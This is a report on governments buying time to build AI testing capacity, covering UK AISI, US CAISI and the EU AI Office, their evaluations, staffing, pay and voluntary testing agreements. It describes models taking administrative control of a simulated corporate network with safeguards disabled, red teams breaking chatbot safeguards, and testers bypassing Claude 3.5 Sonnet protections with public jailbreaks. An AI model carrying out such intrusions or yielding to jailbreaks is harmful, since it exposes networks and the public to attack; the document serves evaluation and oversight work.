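# Buying Time to Build Government Capacity for AI Testing

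## What does it mean to buy time while a government learns to test AI?

Buying time is a strategy for a government that wants to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities but cannot yet do it well. The government relies at first on voluntary agreements with developers, rules that require them to disclose information, or laws that take effect in stages. Meanwhile it hires staff, secures access to models and develops testing methods, and it makes tests compulsory as it learns to run them.

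The tests concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026 these included OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Mythos models and Google's Gemini 4. The same model may draft letters, write software and answer questions about chemistry, so people can't tell from its intended use what dangers it poses and have to test it to find out.

### What an evaluation consists of

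An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, published the results of a fairly simple one in December 2026. AISI had built a simulated computer network for a fictional company with commercial secrets, and called it Zero Energy.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test on a network with separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. The model started on one computer that could reach the network but had no login for it. It had to take administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section and prove it by retrieving the scrambled form of the administrator's password. AISI gave the model only that objective and planted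 no route in for it to find. GPT-6.2 Astra and the slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The test conditions make that result hard to interpret. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the test measured raw ability rather than what an ordinary customer could get the models to do. No human defenders watched the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. These conditions make a real attack look easier than it would be. But a bigger budget or a human steering the models might have improved their performance, and AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

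An official who received only a test score would have trouble knowing how to use it. In its estimate of what government testing would cost, the US think tank IFP says that to get a usable result, evaluators have to try different set-ups to find a model's best performance. They then have to read through hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it solved the problem properly, got there by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty.

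### Why a government wants its own results

Developers run their own evaluations and know their models better than any outsider, but they also choose what to test and publish, and they have products to sell. IFP describes a wide gap in knowledge between industry and government. Companies keep much of what they know secret because of competition, and the briefings policymakers get are rare and tend to be "high-level and sanitized". Weeks after Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model with a strong ability to carry out cyberattacks, the US agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to it.

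A government that waits for a product launch also learns about new models late. In a letter to the British prime minister on November 30, 2026, summarised by the business magazine Inc. Russia, AISI's leaders wrote that companies increasingly use their strongest models in-house for months before releasing them, and may never release some. Developers set their own limits on acceptable risk, and outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to them. Even the letter relied on developers' internal estimates for much of its data.

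Americans long ago stopped relying on carmakers' word alone. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares AI testing with car testing, in which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies in them into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. AI testing is much more limited. The trade body techUK (2024) explained that AISI meant its evaluations as early warnings, not as labels of "safe" or "unsafe", and that the developer still decides whether to release a model.

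There is some evidence that a second tester finds things the first one missed. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found, but none from CAISI, AISI's American counterpart. Being a government agency is evidently not enough for a tester to produce such findings.

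### The dilemma of control

A law requiring government tests immediately would have to specify the tests, or at least what counts as failing them, and early on nobody knows this well. In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a "small, weakly defended network", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. AISI then took five months to design, build and secure a much harder test, Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time it was used. If Parliament had written The Last Ones into law that spring, officials would by December have been running a test that revealed little about the newest models. IFP's budget assumes, more optimistically, that tests can run for many years before they need major updates, but AISI's experience is evidence against this, at least in cyber.

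Waiting for the tests to settle has the opposite defect. The harm that the rules were meant to prevent may come first.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the best-known account of the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still change its course, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). His example was the car, as retold in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996). In 1908 designers could easily have altered the car, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Later, when everyone could see the damage, so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant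 changing them too.

Collingridge thought better forecasting was hopeless. He advised making decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to correct. A voluntary agreement, or a law whose duties take effect in stages, seems to fit this advice, since a government can revise it before much depends on it.

Croy objects to this advice because correctability costs money. Someone has to watch for errors and pay for them when they occur, and nobody can estimate those costs in the early days of a technology. Without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be, a government cannot tell how much to spend on flexibility. The objection is a serious one for AI testing. Keeping the rules loose while learning does little harm if the errors are small, but if one of them is a successful attack on a hospital system, the damage will be hard to undo even if the policy is easy to correct. Croy answers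 that prediction is a matter of degree and that the sensible course changes as knowledge accumulates. This is roughly the case for a testing agency. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* presented the new bodies in Britain, the United States and Singapore as a way for governments to meet Collingridge's dilemma by gathering information about AI risks quickly.

The dilemma is also less absolute than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews four decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds a good deal of success. Regulators did best when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, such as a new industrial process that released known pollutants. They struggled most with new causes of harm, risks that depend on how people respond to an innovation, and capabilities that are diffuse and hard to define.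 Frontier AI seems to present both kinds of problem. A general-purpose model's capabilities are very diffuse, but governments already have experts on some of the harms it could contribute to, such as chemical weapons. That is one reason to begin with tests of cyber, biological and chemical abilities.

The article also distinguishes between the knowledge and the control needed to manage a risk, with control meaning legal authority, administrative capacity and enough political support to act. A testing team mainly adds knowledge, and control may shrink while the team is learning because more companies and customers come to have an interest in leaving the technology unregulated. A government that postpones its rules therefore gives up some control to gain knowledge, which is a bad exchange if it ends up with excellent tests and no power to act on them.

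### Postponing the rules and slowing the technology

People use "buying time" for two different policies. One is to postpone binding rules while a government agency learns to test AI, as Britain has done. In August 2026, its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said ministers would consider compulsory testing before release if regulation seemed the right tool (ITPro, *Reports: UK could consider regulation*, 2026). Two months later, the government promised stronger protections against AI threats. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said these included "no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, 2026).

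The other policy is to slow AI development itself. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar that would ban the development of superintelligent AI and halt AI development more generally until the United States has safety regulations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a milder call for pacing the development of new models, which Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

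Confusing a delay in regulation with a slowdown in AI development leads to overblown claims about voluntary testing, because signing a voluntary testing agreement does not delay the next model. When a government merely postpones its rules, developers continue at full speed. The agency gets months to learn, but the models change during that time, and the public is exposed to the risk in the meantime. If development slowed, the models would change less while the agency learned to test them, but developers and users would have to wait longer for the benefits. A government could also postpone its rules and slow development at the same time.

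### What can fill the gap

Six interim measures recur in the debate. They require very different amounts of government expertise, and the list runs roughly from least to most.

- A disclosure duty makes developers publish or report their own safety plans, test results or accidents. Officials must be able to read the reports and notice what is missing, but they need not run a test.
- Phased entry into force means that a law's duties and enforcement powers start on different dates. Legislators need little expertise on the day they vote, while the agency needs a great deal by the last of the dates.
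- Private auditors inspect developers or their models in the government's place. The government still needs enough knowledge to license the auditors and to recognise a bad one.
- A voluntary testing agreement lets a government body test a developer's models without any legal duty on the developer. It takes real testers with computing power and secure facilities, though they can begin with a few kinds of test and owe nobody a verdict.
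- A short review window gives the government a fixed period to examine a model before release, sometimes with default approval, so that the model goes ahead unless the agency objects in time. The agency needs its tests ready in advance and staff who can reach a judgement against the clock.
- An emergency order blocks or restricts a model at once. Almost any official with the legal authority can sign one, but signing for good reasons takes as much expertise as anything on the list.

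The United States tried an emergency order in 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. CAISI appears to have tested the technology only days earlier. According to Transformer, CAISI's findings had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among presidential advisers and business leaders. Government expertise is of limited use if decision-makers do not have to consult it.

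### Three bodies that do the testing

AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Rishi Sunak's government launched it as the AI Safety Institute at an international summit in November 2023 (AI Safety Institute, 2024). Ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. Jackson (2025) reported in *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* that their press release said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute evaluates frontier models, often before release, and researches how to make them safer. It is not a regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) stress in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on developers' goodwill. Other governments can press developers not to cooperate. In September 2026, news reports said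 the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In October, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express, 2026).

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick shifted its focus towards national security and foreign AI. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026). That autumn CAISI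 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its work includes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page.

Transformer points out that no statute sets out CAISI's responsibilities, and that neither federal agencies nor AI companies have to heed it. An administration can therefore redirect it without asking Congress. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared for the independence of its findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more prominence and money.

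The EU AI Office, a part of the European Commission set up in 2024, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. The Act lets the Commission, working through the Office, demand documents from a developer, run its own evaluations of a model, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. These enforcement powers started in August 2026, a year after developers' duties under the Act began. European legislators fixed that date in advance, so the powers would take effect whether or not the Office had the expertise to use them.

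## How do governments recruit people who can test advanced AI?

Most of the people who can draw out a frontier model's dangerous abilities work for the companies whose models need testing. Governments have to hire them for a fraction of what the industry pays, under personnel rules written for other jobs. Britain has done this better than the United States so far, and salaries explain less of the difference than one might expect.

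### Staff and money

AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They came from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Transformer reported in July that AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which would put the American centre at about 30 people.

Comparisons of AISI's and CAISI's budgets differ because some include a loan to CAISI. In July Transformer put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, and in November ABC News put the ratio at about eight to one. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece from September 2026, gives AISI's annual budget as about £66 million, or roughly $88 million. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal year 2026, and CAISI also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund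 for IT projects, to spend over 2025 and 2026. IFP adds half the loan to the appropriation to get $15 million for 2026, while ABC News counts only the appropriation. The $10 million figure is probably the better guide to CAISI's current funding, since fiscal year 2026 ended in September.

IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people for a year and leave nothing for computing or contractors.

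Britain has also committed money for future years. AISI received £240 million from the government in 2025, according to Mint, and by May 2026 The Star put its total government backing at £360 million. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The £120 million equals nearly two years' spending at the current rate.

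The White House wants CAISI to grow too. *NIST Budget Update*, by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), describes a request to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* asks for 34 new AI positions on top of the 93 in the agency's AI programme, which includes CAISI. If most of the new posts went to CAISI, its staff would roughly double. But the same request would cut NIST's laboratory budget from $844 million to $729 million, and a House committee's version would cut it slightly further.

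Even $28 million would buy only a modest centre. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for basic evaluations and standards, and $84 million to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger body with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus at least $155 million to set up, mostly because it would include a very secure computing facility.

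The EU AI Office is harder to compare with either because only some of its staff work on the safety of frontier models. When the European Commission set it up in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and the Office also promotes the use of AI. The Commission advertised the Office's first technology posts as contract-agent jobs in function group IV, the highest band for contract staff. Contract agents in the Commission can serve for six years at most and normally have to be EU citizens. The Office can therefore hire specialists without making them permanent officials, but it loses their experience when their contracts end.

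### How Britain built its team

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating. Sunak later recalled that the pace surprised even them. That June the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair a new Frontier AI Taskforce with £100 million of initial funding. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November. Hogarth was probably a better recruiter than a career official would have been, because he came from outside the civil service, AI researchers already knew him, and he had Sunak's backing.

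The institute then applied the civil service's pay rules flexibly. UK AISI's *Careers* page says technical staff receive a base salary and a "technical talent allowance", paid together. Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, The Star reported in May 2026. The government also contributes a generous 28.97% of base salary to their pensions, but the allowance is not pensionable.

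The hiring process is fairly short. Technical candidates send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests, and have two to four interviews, including one with the institute's leaders. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at AISI, described the institute's pilot of "Class Approvals", which appear to approve a whole category of posts at once and speed up hiring while keeping the interviews and oversight.

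Recruits do not have to commit to a career in government. Some who gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies told The New York Times that they saw the work as a "tour of duty", and AISI also takes people on secondment and on consulting contracts. It offers recruits things that few employers outside the big developers can. AISI advertises plenty of computing power, access to several frontier models before release, and freedom to pursue research without having to ship a product. In 2023, ministers promised it priority access to the new national supercomputers.

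One recruit, Xander Davies, is a 25-year-old American computer scientist with a Harvard degree who turned down technology jobs in San Francisco. He leads the AISI red team, which attacks models to find weaknesses in their safeguards. Shortly before a New York Times reporter visited, his team broke through the safeguards on what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

AISI has also had turnover among its leaders. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director in September 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, and was still interim the following May. His predecessor, Oliver Ilott, moved up to run AI policy in the parent department. The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has also advised the prime minister on AI since August 2025. By November 2026 the careers page described Geoffrey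 Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. The only technical vacancy it listed was a workplace IT post, just weeks after ministers had announced the extra £120 million, which suggests that more money does not immediately produce more testers.

### The American routes into government

Suppose CAISI wants to hire a researcher who tests models at OpenAI. It would normally hire through the competitive service, where managers have to rank applicants by fixed rules and meet interview quotas. Legislators designed these rules to stop officials from giving jobs to their friends. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) that the rules now mostly slow hiring. They also make it hard to recruit a particular person, which a team of 30 often needs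 to do.

Direct-hire authority lets agencies skip most of this procedure. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, can grant it where candidates are scarce or the need is critical, and has done so for technical AI jobs through 2028. Our researcher might get an offer much sooner, but the salary would be the same. Mahmood thinks agencies have more trouble attracting suitable people than selecting them, and direct hire doesn't do much to attract them.

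A third possibility is the excepted service, a set of appointments outside the competitive hiring rules. Under one category, Schedule A, CAISI could approach the researcher directly. LawAI, a research institute on AI and law, considers this one of the more promising ways to bring in outsiders quickly, since the agency is fairly free to decide what they work on. However, the agency has to pay the whole salary and can't share it with the previous employer.

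The Intergovernmental Personnel Act does allow cost-sharing. It lets an agency borrow someone from a university, a non-profit or a federally funded research centre for a limited period. A tester at RAND, which runs such centres, could join this way, but the OpenAI researcher could not, because the Act excludes for-profit companies. An agency can appoint company staff as experts or consultants, but they may not do work that its regular employees already do. This makes such appointments hard to use at a centre whose regular employees test models.

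LawAI found that even these faster routes routinely take three to six months, about as long as AISI needed to build Zero Energy.

The US Tech Force was supposed to do better by hiring in bulk. OPM announced in December 2025 that the programme would place 1,000 technologists at a time in federal agencies for one or two years. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month. At an event covered by FedScoop (2026), the programme's director estimated that it had hired about 200 people by May 27, 2026, and that roughly ten of them had started work. He hoped for 300 to 500 by the end of the summer. The early bottleneck was getting people started in their jobs after they had an offer.

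Tech Force recruits make $150,000 to $200,000, according to Nextgov's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). The US Digital Corps, an older program for early-career technologists, starts its Washington fellows at $86,000 and has not taken on a class since Trump returned to office. One agency hired all the Digital Corps fellows and lent them to other agencies, as LawAI's *US Tech Force* describes, whereas Tech Force members join their agencies directly and the agencies pay their full salaries. That arrangement does little for an agency with a small budget. Mahmood wants Congress to give OPM $50 million to cover a third of each salary.

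Tech Force may not help CAISI much. It serves the whole federal government, and its applicants range from new graduates to people with a few years' experience. They could build software for a testing team, but few will have worked on a frontier model.

In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited interest from engineers, biologists and cyber experts as potential employees, guest researchers or non-profit partners. But by September 30, 2026, none of the centre's six teams was hiring, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI* page.

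### Pay

The General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal employees, was capped at $195,200 in 2025. Mahmood compares this with median pay of more than $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies. Leading researchers earn far more than the median.

To get around the ceiling, agencies can add an annual bonus of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with OPM's approval, but total pay may not normally exceed $250,600. A 25% bonus alone would bring someone at the top of the scale within a few thousand dollars of that limit. OPM can lift the limit for posts it considers critical. NIST also has special pay scales for senior scientists, which IFP thinks CAISI must use for its team leaders.

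AISI's £145,000 is worth about $195,000, almost exactly the top of the American scale. The two governments therefore offer testers similar pay, yet AISI's team is more than three times as large as CAISI's. Recruiting is easier for AISI partly because private-sector salaries are lower in London than in San Francisco. Still, the comparison suggests that CAISI could recruit many more people at current pay if it had the budget for the posts and could offer a stable place to work. Neither body can match industry pay, but AISI's record suggests that they may not need to, at least for a team of about a hundred.

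### Clearances and citizenship

AISI can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, so Davies can lead a red team in London. AISI's administrators and policy staff have to meet the civil service's stricter nationality rules. CAISI requires US citizenship for every job, which rules out many of the AI experts already living in America.

Some testing requires a security clearance, which further limits who can be hired. Testing whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon, for instance, means comparing its answers with classified facts. In the United States, a Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence can take six months to more than a year, according to LawAI. Rules on past drug use deter or disqualify some candidates, particularly around Silicon Valley.

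Britain's AISI is open to foreigners, but security vetting limits their access to classified work. The middle levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. Not every AISI job needs vetting, so a newcomer can start work without it. But Wallich points out that experts without a long history in Britain cannot share what they know in classified settings. The person who best understands how a model failed a test may be unable to attend the meeting where officials discuss how to respond.

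### Shares in AI companies

Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined the taskforce, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023. By May 2026 investors were discussing a valuation of $900 billion, more than 200 times as much, though new share issues would have diluted his stake. Hogarth called the decision to sell "expensive" but right.

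Employees of AI companies face the same choice on a smaller scale, because much of their pay comes as stock options or restricted shares. An American official who takes part in decisions affecting a company generally can't keep a financial interest in it. LawAI considers these rules necessary but thinks they especially deter people from short stints, since someone who joins for six months may have to give up years of future gains. Officials may also face restrictions on the work they can do after they leave.

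The rules probably skew recruitment towards people who own little, such as recent graduates, and a few who are already rich. Mid-career researchers, who may know the most about how companies build frontier models, have the most to lose.

### Hiring from the industry without being captured by it

A regulator is "captured" when it serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. Hiring testers from AI developers can contribute to this. A tester who hopes to return to a developer may avoid offending it. Even testers who don't plan to return may share the developer's view of which risks matter, because they learned the work there.

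There are few places to learn how to test advanced AI outside the companies that develop it. LawAI interviewed people across government, industry and research, and concluded that most American AI security talent works outside government, with hundreds of safety and security researchers at the leading developers. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI, and AISI employs former OpenAI and Google staff. A testing body that excluded such people would have to rely more on what developers told it, which is another form of industry capture.

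AISI's record is some evidence against the fear that testers will favor their former employers. The Star reported that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Google's. But reporting flaws is a fairly easy test of independence, because developers like to hear about flaws they can fix before customers or attackers find them. Telling a former employer that its product should not go on sale would be much harder, and AISI has no power to stop a release. It also shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, so outsiders can check only part of its work.

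Selling shares resolves only the most obvious conflict of interest. An agency can also temporarily bar staff from decisions about their former employers, and have them work with colleagues from universities and the security services who have never worked for a developer. AISI's staff have this mix of backgrounds. Publishing results would also help, because other experts could then see whether a tester had been lenient with a company. The Trump administration removed this check on CAISI in June 2026 by stopping it from publishing its model assessments.

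### Appointments and politics

Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lasted four days as CAISI's director in April 2026. Accounts of his removal differ. The Commerce Department told the Daily Signal that it had chosen someone else while Burns was still being onboarded (Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards the company.

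Burns's removal seems to have had more to do with the government's dispute with Anthropic, his former employer, than with guarding against capture. The Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic in February for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Burns would have overseen tests of Anthropic's models and those of its rivals, but if a past job at a developer were disqualifying in itself, it would have disqualified Christiano too.

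Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July after about three months. Straight Arrow News counted him as the third head of American AI testing to leave in roughly a year. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head alongside his main job. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

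Britain also has a tester, Leung, who advises the prime minister. But AISI keeps its own leadership and still publishes some of its research, while CAISI had neither a permanent head nor public reports when its officials got their new bosses. A researcher weighing an offer from the centre may care as much about the risk of losing the job over an old employer, or of never seeing the work published, as about the salary.

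### Promotion and retention

Keeping testers is a separate problem from finding them. Wallich says rigid promotion structures in the British civil service frustrate specialists. Practices meant to ensure fair hiring can also make it harder to build a technical team. When recruiters hide candidates' names and ask everyone the same questions, they may overlook the person who wrote the standard paper on the subject.

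American agencies have an older workforce and a morale problem. Mahmood cites figures from 2018 showing four times as many federal technology specialists over 60 as under 30, and a survey in which only 47% of workers thought the government recognised differences in performance. NIST, CAISI's parent body, has also been losing staff. By early 2026 it had lost more than 700 positions since Trump took office in 2025, according to a NIST laboratory director whose remarks CyberScoop reported. His laboratory, which works on IT testing and standards, had lost about 89 employees and had 289 left.

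Short terms of service make some turnover inevitable. Newcomers bring fresh knowledge of how companies build and test models, but an agency has to write down what it learns. Otherwise, when the person who built a test leaves, the agency loses the knowledge of why the test works and which results to distrust. Wallich and a colleague also spread AISI's knowledge by developing training on frontier AI that has reached more than 400 civil servants, some of whom will presumably still be in government after the specialists have gone.

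### Borrowing testers and equipment

No testing body can employ an expert in everything, but other parts of government already have much of the knowledge it lacks. In November 2024, CAISI's predecessor set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI still chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members, including the Defense Department, the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories. Members lend specialists and equipment, help develop tests, and attack models in joint exercises. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were members.

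A small centre like CAISI gains a great deal from borrowing other agencies' staff. The Energy Department's laboratories look after America's nuclear weapons, so their staff already hold the clearances and know which answers from a model would be dangerous. CAISI's own staff know how to get the model to give those answers. But each agency has its own work to do and can call its people back.

CAISI also draws on industry expertise. In February 2025 it announced a research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds testing infrastructure for governments and businesses. The first product came out 20 months later. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that measures how much a model helps a novice with tasks that could be used for good or harm. Older tests had mostly used openly harmful requests.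 Experts wrote DualChem's questions, and evaluators with doctorate-level knowledge reviewed them.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. On average, the models got roughly half the answers right, and the best got about 67%. Even when a model recognised that a question might have a harmful use, it usually answered. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

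The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale had the capacity to build the test. The questions stay private because models may learn the answers to a widely circulated test. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions itself. He also said the company could do the same in any field the government cares about.

That offer is useful, but Scale sells evaluation services and would like more of this work. Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Nothing suggests that this affected DualChem, but a government using the test should be able to check for itself that no developer has seen the questions in advance.

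Federally funded research centres are a middle option. Organisations such as MITRE and RAND already work for the US government under long-term contracts, and some of their staff hold clearances. LawAI suggests adding crisis clauses to these contracts in advance and paying some experts a retainer, so that work can start immediately in an emergency. New framework contracts take a long time to set up, so an agency that waits for an emergency will probably be too late. The European Commission has also sought outside contractors. In 2025 it issued a tender worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety, with separate lots for dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

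Partners can also supply computing power for tests that only involve sending a model questions, since the evaluator can do that over the developer's own connection. Some tests need the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and for those the agency has to run the model itself and keep it safe from foreign spies. The Federation of American Scientists cites other researchers' estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, far fewer than the 16,000 that trained one version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Protecting the chips would be the expensive part. The federation proposes starting with the Energy Department's classified computers while the government builds a more secure facility.

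IFP's budget gives a rough idea of how much outside help an agency can use before it stops being able to judge the work. It sets aside only a tenth as much for contractors and grants as for staff and overheads. IFP also wants CAISI to run and review some general capability tests that industry already does well, so that the government has an independent check.

An agency needs to be able to decide what a contractor tests, because a contractor asked to measure risk in general will tend to measure what it already knows how to measure. The agency should also have people who can repeat part of a test on a new model without the contractor and read the transcripts to see why the model passed or failed. Otherwise, it will have only a score, which it will struggle to defend when a developer disputes it.

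### Surge hiring for emergencies

LawAI argues that the government should call on outsiders within days or weeks of a crisis, such as the theft of a frontier model or a wave of AI-assisted attacks, rather than try to employ everyone it might need. Hundreds of permanent specialists at competitive salaries would cost too much, and their knowledge would go out of date as models changed.

Its most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. The government would vet and clear experts from companies, universities and non-profits in advance, train them together, and protect their jobs while they served, much as it does for military reservists. Mahmood proposes a similar Tech Force Reserve, whose members could work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their employers. He would start with a $100 million pilot at the Pentagon. He would also let each agency hire up to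 20 "Highly Qualified AI Experts" outside the normal rules on hiring and pay, as the Pentagon can already do with other specialists.

Smaller reforms might come sooner. Congress could open the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to company employees, and OPM could create a Schedule A category for AI security experts. Agencies could list the experts they already have and accept one another's clearances. LawAI doubts that any of its proposals, except possibly the reserve corps, would be enough alone.

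A reserve makes the conflict of interest worse. Hogarth sold his shares, but a reservist would normally keep both their shares and their job, and might then examine a competitor's model or their employer's own. Developers may also not want to lend their best people. LawAI notes that a crisis would make these experts more valuable to their companies just when the government wanted them.

Reservists would also need to join an experienced team that knows which expert to call, has the model running in a secure place, and can explain what the government has already tried. LawAI found that federal hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to recruit and assess such experts quickly, and that agencies could end up competing for the same few people. With about 30 staff and an acting head who also runs NIST, CAISI would struggle to direct a large group of newcomers in their first week.

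## What have voluntary AI testing agreements achieved?

Since 2023, voluntary agreements have given British and American testers early access to many frontier models, and developers have fixed flaws that the testers found. Under the agreements, developers decide whether to release their models. In June 2026 the US government overrode one developer's release decision and persuaded another to launch more slowly. CAISI, which had been testing models under the agreements for nearly two years, had little part in either case.

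### Promises and first agreements

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight promises to President Biden's White House. The promises included letting both employees and outsiders test new models before release, guarding the models' weights against theft, and publishing what the models could and could not do. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple the following July. The White House did not name a tester or set a penalty for breaking a promise.

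That November, at the Bletchley Park summit where Sunak launched AISI, leading developers and a group of governments agreed to work together on testing models before release. The agreement was loosely worded, and developers were slow to give access. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet let AISI test a model before release, while Google DeepMind had given it some early access. Meta's Nick Clegg objected to having to satisfy separate testers in every country.

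The next round of promises was easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the following February. Each would say which risks it considered intolerable, and would hold back a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report on the model, and 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its word. Google had labelled the early version experimental. A promise about what happens before "release" constrains a company less if it can offer a model to the public under such a label.

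In August 2024, CAISI signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not include other frontier developers or provide for telling the public about the tests.

CAISI and AISI published a report on their first joint test, of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024. By then the model had been on the market for about a month. In most cases, the American testers got past the model's built-in protections using publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

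### How a test under an agreement works

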